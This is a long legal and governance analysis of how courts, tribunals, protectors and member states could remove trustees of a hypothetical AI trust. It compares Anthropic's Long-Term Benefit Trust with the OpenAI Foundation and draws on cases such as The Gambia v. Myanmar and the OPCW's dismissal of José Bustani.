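Under the *Letterstedt* test, a judge could remove the five trustees accused of favouring one government even without finding that they did. It might be enough that they concealed logs and that other governments would no longer deal with them. But any trustee who serves eight billion people will face hostility from some government or movement, and a rival could stir up hostility and then cite it in court. A removal clause should count a loss of confidence only if the trustees' own conduct caused it.

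A court can also act before deciding who is right. An English judge hearing an urgent request normally asks whether there is a serious question to try. The judge then compares the harm of wrongly granting the order with the harm of wrongly refusing it, and considers whether money could compensate for either.

The applicant usually has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If the order stopped the world's most capable AI system for a month, the compensation could be billions of dollars, which few charities or small countries could pay. A removal clause could cap the sum for applicants who act in good faith.

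A court asked to remove any of the five trustees would face four questions: whether the claimant may sue, whether the court has authority over the defendant, what standard to apply, and whether anyone would obey its order.

### Who may sue in a national court

American federal courts turn away people whose only complaint is one that everybody shares. If a trustee betrayed all of humanity, everyone would have the same complaint, so perhaps nobody could sue in federal court. State courts set their own rules about who can sue. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* let a donor sue under California law.

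A lawsuit in San Francisco is testing how far members of the public who aren't donors can get in court. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into stronger ones.

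A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made that easier for organisations to show, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) explains that a group's spending to counter an unlawful practice can count as such a loss if the practice threatens a mission the group already had and the money was not spent on the lawsuit itself. That is probably why the nonprofits' complaint mentions that one of them, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, moved resources from other work to AI risks.

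If this argument succeeds, a small charity could gain the right to bring a question about all of humanity to court by spending some of its own money. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes.

The companies can also argue that legislators should decide whether to stop the development of stronger AI. That is a major policy question, and California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would draw them into complicated economic policy. A court would find it much easier to hear a claim that five named trustees broke a written duty.

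Outsiders would also have difficulty getting evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on press reports of rogue AI agents and on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Trustees who were secretly serving one government would be unlikely to make public statements that outsiders could use against them.

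The nonprofits, like California in its November suit against OpenAI, are not asking the court to remove anyone. Some states have also asked courts to restrict development. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it's unclear from the statement whether the motion caused the pause.

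### Immunity, politics and national pressure

National courts are strongest at enforcement. An English judge can transfer trust property to new trustees without the old trustees' signatures, and can jail people who defy the order. But the judge must first have authority over the trustee.

If an international organisation controlled the AI system, national courts might have no power to remove it. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the UN had not waived its immunity. Foreign governments have immunity too, although many countries make an exception for commercial activity. A treaty that set up an AI trust could waive immunity in advance for removal cases.

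American judges also refuse to decide what they call political questions. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed several signs of such a question, including that the Constitution gives the matter to another branch or that judges have no workable standard for deciding it. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on this doctrine when it refused to review a 1998 American missile strike on a medicine factory in Sudan. If the five trustees were reserving the best models for the American armed forces, their lawyers would probably cite that case.

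A legislature can even interfere in a case that is under way. In 2014 Congress told federal courts to dismiss any lawsuit over a piece of tribal land in Michigan, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2018. Congress could try to protect trustees in the same way if it thought they were giving the United States an advantage over China. Even if American judges ignored such pressure, people in other countries might not believe they had.

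### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has 15 judges from different countries. Only states can sue or be sued there, so nobody could sue the five trustees. A state could instead sue the government the trustees favoured or the government of the country where they work. That government must have consented to the court's authority, often by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ.

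The General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised UN bodies can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. No state can veto the opinion, but it is normally not binding. The process can also be slow. The General Assembly asked about states' duties on climate change in March 2023, and the court answered in July 2025.

A treaty can give an ICJ advisory opinion more force. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, the UN and a member state must accept the court's opinion as decisive in certain disputes between them. Similarly, trustees could lose office under an AI trust's terms if the court advises that they committed a serious breach.

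### Duties owed to every state

A state normally sues over harm to itself or its own citizens. But every state owes some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, to all other states. Lawyers call these duties *erga omnes* ("towards everyone"). Under some treaties, each member owes duties to all the other members, and any of them can complain of a breach.

The Gambia used this rule to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention on behalf of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It filed the case on 11 November 2019 (39 Essex, *International Court of Justice Gives Judgment on the Preliminary Objections*, 2022). Myanmar objected that the victims were not Gambian. It also argued that The Gambia's right to sue, if it had one, depended on that of Myanmar's neighbour Bangladesh, which could not sue because it had opted out of the Convention's disputes clause (Mondaq, *The Gambia v Myanmar*).

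In July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected these objections. It held that all parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them can sue without showing a special interest, whatever the victims' nationality. Bhachawat (2022) records the vote on this point as 15 to 1, with Judge Xue dissenting. In 1966, by contrast, the court rejected the case Ethiopia and Liberia brought over South West Africa.

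The International Court of Justice gave its final judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, it held that Myanmar had committed genocide. It ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to restore their property or pay compensation, and to report on this within two years, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) calls this the first time the court has ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured.

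States could write the same rule into a treaty on an AI trust, so that The Gambia could sue the United States or China for protecting disloyal trustees. Courts have not yet recognised a general duty to all states about the use of AI, so the treaty would have to create one. It would also need a clause giving the ICJ authority to hear such cases. In 1995 the court accepted that states owe a duty to everyone to respect the right of peoples to self-determination, but it still refused to hear Portugal's case about East Timor, because it would have had to judge Indonesia's conduct and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

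The right to sue also doesn't make a state a good representative. In *Standing Is Not Representation*, Bajpai (2026) asks who will speak for the Rohingya when the court considers compensation. A government that sued over an AI trust might settle the case in return for cheap access to the system.

The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, although the court ordered interim protection within about ten weeks. The standard of proof also required the court to be "fully convinced" of an intent to destroy the group, and the six dissenters thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the killings. A similar standard would help a guilty trustee that could offer an innocent explanation for favouring one government. The treaty should set a lower standard, at least for suspending a trustee.

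It is unclear whether the ICJ would order a government to dismiss anyone. EJIL: Talk! reports that the judges thought ordering Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya would go beyond what was appropriate. A treaty could avoid this problem by making removal automatic once the court finds a breach.

### When a state ignores the court

Myanmar can't appeal, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) pointed out before the ruling. But its government called the decision unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If a state disobeys an ICJ judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winning side go to the Security Council, which may decide on measures to enforce it.

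Article 94 is of little use against a permanent member of the Council. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels called the Contras and mining its harbours. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and withdrew from the case when it lost that argument. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law, had to stop, and owed compensation. That year Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras.

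Nicaragua then went to the Security Council. On 28 October, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly made a similar call a few days later but could not enforce it. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid the compensation.

China or the United States could likewise ignore an order to stop protecting trustees who served its interests. Other governments could still respond on their own. *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (Special Advisory Council, 2026) includes trade measures and sanctions in its Myanmar roadmap, as well as action in the Security Council. These measures would work better against Myanmar than against a country with the world's most capable AI system.

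### Can judges decide what benefits humanity?

Even a court whose orders everyone obeys needs a rule to apply. Suppose the trustees devote half of the system's computing power to cancer research and none to crop diseases. Work on either problem could save millions of lives, and judges have no legal method for ranking the two. If they ranked them anyway, they would be making policy for the whole world without a vote.

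English judges faced a smaller version of this problem in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). A woman had left property to a bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The court held the trust invalid because nobody could tell whether a trustee with such a vague task was carrying it out.

A drafter can answer this objection by giving the trustees narrower duties as well as the broad purpose:

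- Conflicts of interest. Did a trustee accept money or a promise of office from a government?
- Reporting. Did the trustees give inspectors complete usage logs by the deadline?
- Use limits. Did any government get a model before the others, or use one for a purpose that the terms forbid?

Judges regularly decide questions like these. Delaware's courts generally defer to honest business decisions by a company's directors, but they can require directors with a conflict of interest to prove that a deal was entirely fair. An AI trust could use the same rule, so that if one government got better access than others, the trustees would have to justify it. This would be easier to arrange than requiring outsiders to prove a secret bargain.

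Trustees could still obey every narrow rule while favouring one government through their choice of research. If the drafter added hundreds more rules to prevent this, the trustees' lawyers would look for gaps in them. It may be better to leave disputes about priorities to an assembly or council. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea similarly lets a special chamber of judges decide whether the International Seabed Authority broke the rules, but doesn't let the judges substitute their own discretion for the Authority's.

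On the narrower questions, judges have advantages over governments that vote. They hear both sides and publish their reasons, whereas a General Assembly vote produces a total and some speeches. The Privy Council explained why the Board of Executors had to be removed, and cleared it of concealing the disputed charges in its later accounts. The Gambia's judgment runs to 646 paragraphs, and the six dissenters published their own reasoning, so outsiders can check the argument.

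Judges are also more independent than diplomats, who vote as their governments instruct. But Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo (2005) found strong evidence in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* that ICJ judges favour the states that appoint them.

### Designing a special tribunal

States or a settlor could create a tribunal just for the AI trust. Its rules could let any member state, any trustee, or a public advocate bring a case. The advocate would have to consider complaints from individuals. One judge could reject hopeless cases at the start. Trustees would accept the tribunal's authority as a condition of taking office.

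How judges are appointed matters most, because a government that can block appointments can shut the tribunal down. The World Trade Organization's appeals body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear new cases. To prevent this, judges could stay in office until their successors take over, and an outside official could fill any seat that governments leave empty for too long.

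Choosing each panel of judges by lottery would help against bribery. Suppose the registrar draws seven judges at random for each case from a pool of 30, six of whom are loyal to the favoured government. Loyal judges would have only about a 1.6% chance of forming a majority, but about an 83% chance of holding at least one seat. Even one loyal judge could pass secret evidence to the government, so the tribunal should also bar judges with ties to any government named in the case.

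If evidence against a trustee came from a spy, showing it to the trustee could get the spy killed, but a trustee who never sees it can't answer it. In some British immigration cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the accused, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detained people must still learn enough about the allegations to give their lawyers useful instructions. A court deciding whether to remove a trustee could follow the same rule and refuse to rely on evidence unless the trustee has been told its substance.

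The judges would also need help to read usage logs or tell whether someone had altered a model. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a court can choose at least two scientific or technical experts to sit with the judges without a vote. In an AI case, many of the best experts would have worked for the trustee or a competitor. The court could pick one from each and publish their written advice, leaving out anything secret, so that both parties could challenge it.

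A deadline would keep the trustees from winning by delay. The rules of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea call for a hearing within 15 days of a request to release a detained ship, and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends. An AI tribunal could decide whether to suspend the trustees that quickly. Removal would take longer, perhaps six months, because the judges would have to establish what five people had secretly agreed to do. The AI tribunal's rules should also specify whether suspended trustees return if it misses its deadline.

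Finally, the treaty could give the tribunal's orders the force of national court orders. Countries that have joined the Law of the Sea Convention must enforce decisions of its seabed chamber as they would those of their own highest court. With a similar clause, police in any member country could act on a removal order without a second trial. The clause would not bind countries outside the treaty, so the countries where the AI system runs would have to join.

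## Naming a protector or letting trustees police themselves

Even a fast tribunal might take six months to remove a trustee. A settlor who wants a quicker method can name a protector, someone who is not a trustee but has powers over the trustees, often including the power to dismiss them by signing a letter. A settlor can instead let the trustees choose and replace one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on overseers who choose their own colleagues.

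### What a protector does

Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the late twentieth century, when wealthy families were moving money to trust companies in places such as Bermuda and the Cook Islands, often to save tax or to keep it from creditors. A family in Toronto might know nothing about its trustee in the South Pacific and want a friend or the family lawyer to keep watch as protector. Settlors could not safely watch the trustee themselves, because a tax office or a creditor might argue that they had never really given the money away.

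A protector has only the powers that the deed grants. Common ones are powers to:

- remove trustees and appoint new ones;
- approve or veto major decisions, such as the sale of a family company;
- add or exclude beneficiaries; and
- move the trust to another country and change the law that governs it.

An AI trust is for everyone, so its protector should not be able to exclude beneficiaries. The protector also should not be able to move the trust away from the courts that supervise it.

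If the nine trustees had a protector, then on the day the report emerged she could dismiss the five accused of favouring one government. She would not need a vote, and she would need proof only if the deed required it. But the favoured government would have to bribe or threaten only her to get the other four dismissed instead. Most of humanity would also never have heard of her.

### Whether a protector must serve the beneficiaries

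Whether a power is fiduciary or personal depends on the deed and the country. The holder of a fiduciary power must use it for the beneficiaries or the trust's purpose, while the holder of a personal power may use it selfishly. English courts usually treat a power to appoint trustees as fiduciary. In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), a judge held that the people with that power could not appoint one of themselves.

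American law offers less protection. The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017, another model statute for American states, generally gives a person who directs a trustee the same duties as a trustee, but the act does not cover a power to appoint or remove trustees. A drafter who wants the protector to owe duties to humanity should write them into the deed.

Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker, was the protector of five New Zealand trusts that held about $95 million of assets and that he could also benefit from. The deeds let him dismiss the trustees with or without cause. In 2017 an English judge held that his powers were personal, meaning he could use them for his own ends, and that he had therefore never really given up the property, so his creditors could reach it. A protector who could dismiss the trustees of an AI trust for any reason would in effect control the AI.

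### Grand View and the purpose of a power

A person with a fiduciary power may use it only for the purpose the settlor granted it for, even if the deed contains no such limit. The leading modern case is the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022). It concerned a trustee's power, but the same principle applies to a protector's fiduciary powers.

The founders of Formosa Plastics, a Taiwanese industrial group, had two trusts set up in Bermuda on the same day in 2001. One, the Global Resource Trust, was for their descendants. The other, the Wang Family Trust, had charitable and non-charitable purposes but, despite its name, no beneficiaries. The trustee of the Global Resource Trust could add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons". The Privy Council records that in May 2005 this trustee's directors, who were also directors of the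 Wang Family Trust's trustee, decided to exclude the whole family and transfer everything to the Wang Family Trust.

Read literally, the deed allowed the trustee to exclude the whole family, and Bermuda's Court of Appeal upheld the decision. But the Privy Council held that the decision was void because it was inconsistent with the purpose of the power, as Mourant's *Privy Council clarifies the proper purpose rule* explains. The power was meant to benefit the family, so the trustee could not use it to cut all of them out.

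According to Mithani, in *The Privy Council considers the purpose of a trust*, the judges found no overriding principle that trustees must always use their powers in the beneficiaries' interest, and whether a particular power carries that duty depends on the facts. This makes the rule useful for an AI trust set up as a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. The deed could state that the protector may remove trustees only to keep the AI system working for everyone. If the protector then dismissed four honest trustees to please a government, a court could declare the dismissals void.

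The Privy Council ruled more than 17 years after the directors' decision. A dismissed trustee who sued at once could get a much faster answer, but even a few days would be enough to copy a model's weights. A void dismissal also causes confusion, because the dismissed trustees never lawfully left and their replacements may have had no authority to act. The deed could reduce this risk by suspending trustees, rather than dismissing them, until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

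### Who can remove the protector

A settlor names a protector because trustees may betray the trust. But the protector may betray it too, so someone has to be able to remove the protector, and that person may also be corrupt. This is the regress problem, and adding another supervisor doesn't solve it because nobody supervises the last one.

Fixed terms help because they end a protector's power without anyone having to act. If a government corrupts a protector at a random point in a three-year term, the protector has 18 months left on average, compared with six months in a one-year term. However, a protector who wants another term has to please whoever decides on it. A single, non-renewable term avoids this, though somebody still has to choose the next protector.

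Another option is to let the protector and the trustees dismiss each other. The risk is that either side could escape removal by dismissing the other first. For example, guilty trustees who hear about an investigation could dismiss the protector before it ends. The deed could suspend the trustees' power to dismiss the protector once the protector gives notice of charges, but a guilty protector could then stay in office by inventing charges.

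A third body can stop guilty trustees from dismissing the protector directly. Suppose the protector can remove the trustees, the trustees can remove a review panel, and the panel can remove the protector. If the trustees also chose the panel's new members, they could appoint friends who would dismiss the protector for them. Whoever removes an office-holder should therefore not choose the replacement.

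Most deeds ultimately rely on a court to police the protector. In 2012, for example, Jersey's Royal Court removed a protector who saw himself as the enforcer of the settlor's wishes. Judges can be corrupt too, but they already have appeal courts and disciplinary bodies above them, so the settlor doesn't have to create any. Someone still has to bring the case, and the deed should let any single trustee do so, because a majority may be helping the protector.

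### Anthropic's trust in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's original design.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which let its trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, from one at first to three out of five. The trust does not own the AI. The directors oversee the company that controls it. In an AI trust, Anthropic's board would be the trustee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be more like a protector, so the regress problem applies directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

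The 2023 design answered that problem in several ways:

- Trustees served one-year terms, and the trustees themselves elected their successors.
- The trust was a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it had no beneficiaries to enforce it. Anthropic could enforce it, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trustees gained more board seats.

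The power of stockholders to change the trust drew the most criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If the required majority was low, or a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees could do nothing those investors opposed.

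The trustees' job is to stand up to people with enormous sums at stake, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also warns that a trust agreement could easily leave them without practical power, even if nobody intended this. The critics showed only that outsiders had no way to tell whether the trust was powerless.

### Whom Anthropic's trustees can remove

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the majority is four of the seven seats, and that one of the four needs an additional approval.

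The trustees exercise their power over Anthropic mainly through these directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they learned that Anthropic was secretly giving one government its best models, they could advise the company to stop but could not order it to. They would have to put directors on the board who would vote to stop the arrangement or dismiss the executives responsible.

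The additional approval could matter a great deal in such a crisis. If the trustees removed all four of their directors but could not get approval for the fourth replacement, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders.

A tie of this kind was already possible in 2026. In April, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. The right to elect a majority of the board gives trustees much less control if they leave a seat empty.

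Removing directors may become harder once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders dismiss the directors of such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, but a company's charter can allow dismissal without cause. A drafter who copies this structure should state that the trust can dismiss its directors at any time without cause.

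### Who can remove or overrule Anthropic's trustees

Trustees still serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. According to Zinner, existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so the company's leaders learn about a new trustee in advance. Zinner does not describe the committee as having a veto.

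One-year terms protect against a single bad trustee, because the other trustees can decline to renew the appointment, but they do little against a corrupt majority. If three of the five trustees were serving one government, they could let the other two trustees' terms run out and appoint allies in their place, which would give that government control of all five seats within a year.

The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The ordinary shares have the other 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the Class F share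 ends only after the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, which would require at least five of them to leave.

The 50.1% vote does not by itself let the founders fill the trust's four seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust, but only if employees join them. Employees other than the founders have their own Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters and no right to profits.

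Older accounts of how to change the trust may no longer apply. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a threshold of 85% of voting power and a separate route that depended on the founders' stock. Those rules come from a charter that Anthropic used as a private company. By early October 2026, loops found no provision in the amended charter for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Anthropic then adopted another charter for the listing, so the 85% figure is not a reliable guide to the current rule.

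The trust agreement was still private when loops wrote. Anthropic has since filed it with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as Exhibit 99.1, next to the founders' agreement. Outsiders can now check the terms, which partly answers AI Lab Watch's complaint. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

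### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, under the agreement with California described earlier. This is a wider power than Anthropic's trustees have, and no founder holds a special share with the right to elect the rest of the board.

The foundation's directors, who choose their own successors, can also remove one another. The nonprofit's board did this in 2023, when it removed Sam Altman from the board and dismissed him as chief executive. If a majority betrayed the mission, the attorneys general would have to go to court.

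Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so voting to remove the company's directors for misconduct could mean voting to remove themselves. The foundation owns about 26% of the business, so stopping a profitable but harmful use of AI would reduce its wealth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the result is better than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

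The two states' conditions reduce the overlap a little by keeping the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation added to its board Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Neither he nor Kolter has a vote at the company, so they can raise an alarm there but can't outvote the colleagues who sit on both boards.

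| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it can remove | The four it elects, out of seven | All of them |
| Who chooses its members | Its existing trustees | Its existing directors |
| Financial interest in the company | None for the trustees | The foundation owns about 26% |
| Overlap with the company's board | The trustees are a separate body | Many directors sit on both |
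| Who else could step in | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The attorneys general, through a court |

### Why the designers kept outsiders out

Anthropic mainly argues that people who profit from AI should not make the final decisions about its risks. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. Letting investors remove trustees would undo this, because trustees who wanted to delay a profitable model would know that investors could dismiss them for it.

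The share structure also makes Anthropic hard to buy. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the offering, by Zinner's figures, but their shares carry no general votes. Even someone who bought every ordinary share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. This helps against a government that tries to take over an AI company by buying its shares, but not against one that bribes or threatens trustees.

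The designers also wanted to be able to correct their mistakes. In 2023 they described the trust as an experiment and cited the stockholders' supermajority as a safeguard in case it failed. The 2026 prospectus similarly provides for the trust's stock to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL reports. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

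Without an override like this, five people who choose their own successors could go wrong and stay in office indefinitely. But an override also exposes honest trustees to dismissal or defeat, so the motives of the people who hold it matter. At Anthropic, they include the founders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, which were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but each would still have about $4 billion. The founders could help to overrule trustees whose chief qualification is that, unlike the founders, they have no money at stake.

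Anthropic answers in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology well and have been publicly committed to the mission for years. An outside protector might have neither advantage. But this answer depends on who the founders are, and it would not justify giving the same power to the founders of another company.

### Nobody who answers to humanity

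None of the people who can remove or overrule Anthropic's trustees represents the public. The trustees choose each other, the founders got their role by starting the company, and Anthropic hires the employees. OpenAI's foundation has the same weakness, since the attorneys general who supervise it answer only to their own states' voters.

In October 2026 the trust's four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who sits on a panel that advises the US government on national security. Nothing suggests that any of them is disloyal, but if someone accused Anthropic of favouring the United States, people in China or Brazil would have little reason to trust these four to investigate.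 Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

Delaware law gives stockholders a limited way to act for the public. In a listed public benefit corporation, stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. At $83 each, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which a large charity could afford but a farmer in Kenya could not. The law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A suit against the directors would also not remove the trustees.

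A company could keep most of this structure and still give the public a role. For example, its trust agreement could reserve one of the five seats for someone chosen by a global citizens' assembly. That trustee would be in a minority but would see the same papers as the others and could warn the public. The agreement could also let that trustee alone ask a court to remove a colleague, with the trust paying the legal costs. The other four should have no power to end that trustee's term, or they could do so before the case reached a judge.

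## Setting the grounds and procedure: how heads of international organizations have been removed

Whoever can remove a trustee needs rules on when to do so and what steps to take first. Member states have rarely dismissed the head of an international organisation. They did so in 2002 and 2026, but had no complete procedure when either dispute began.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The Convention lets member states appoint a director-general for four years and renew the appointment once, but it has no rule for dismissing one.

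José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the members renewed it by acclamation, so he was due to serve until May 2005. By January 2002 the United States wanted him to leave:

1. American officials asked Brazil to recall him. Brazil replied that it was satisfied with his work and had no say in his future.
2. On 28 February the United States asked Bustani directly to resign, and he refused.
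3. In March it put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members. Seventeen voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. It needed two-thirds of all the members, or 28 votes, so it failed.
4. The United States then got a third of the OPCW's 145 members to support a special session of the Conference, where every member can vote.
5. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

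The motion succeeded in the Conference partly because the voting rule was different. Stanič (2004) explains in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* that the Conference needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", so abstentions don't count. A government that wanted to keep Bustani therefore had to vote no rather than abstain. He had warned governments about this three weeks earlier, in a letter included in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002).

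The 48 votes to dismiss him were 87% of the yes and no votes. But 113 states attended, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), so only 42% of those attending and a third of all members voted to dismiss him. He would have stayed if 18 of the abstaining states had voted no.

### The charges and the threat to withhold money

The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's finances, demoralising its staff and undermining the Executive Council. It also objected that he had offered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq that it considered the Security Council's business. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) also reports the claim that he threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt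 to remove his deputy.

Bustani answered that auditors had never reported any mismanagement, and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington. He blamed the drop in inspections on inadequate budgets and late payments by members, including the United States. He thought the real objection to him was that he was too independent.

He also offered to let any independent body investigate him, but said the United States would not accept this. The members therefore voted without an impartial account of the facts. Some of the criticism may have been fair. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also thought the OPCW was poorly managed and not open enough.

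The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and, according to an OPCW official quoted by Brugger, implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some governments may have voted against him to save the organisation's funding. After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up its overdue payments.

A government that paid a fifth of an AI trust's costs could put similar pressure on whoever votes on removal. A drafter can reduce this danger by giving the trust an endowment, or by requiring governments to pay several years in advance.

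### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. Its *Judgment No. 2232* set aside his dismissal in July 2003.

The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority to hear the case, because a director-general was the staff's superior and not a staff member, and because the Conference had made a political decision. The tribunal held that Bustani was an international civil servant like the rest of the staff. It ruled that ending a civil servant's term early was an administrative decision, "even if it is based on political considerations", and that it could review the decision even though the Conference was the OPCW's highest body.

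The OPCW also objected that Bustani had not used its internal appeals process. The tribunal replied that he could hardly have appealed to a board set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision.

The tribunal accepted that the members had called the special session correctly. But the Conference's decision gave only one reason for dismissing Bustani, a "lack of confidence" in him, which the tribunal found extremely vague. The United States had made more specific charges, and most members who voted had probably agreed with them, but the decision included none of these charges.

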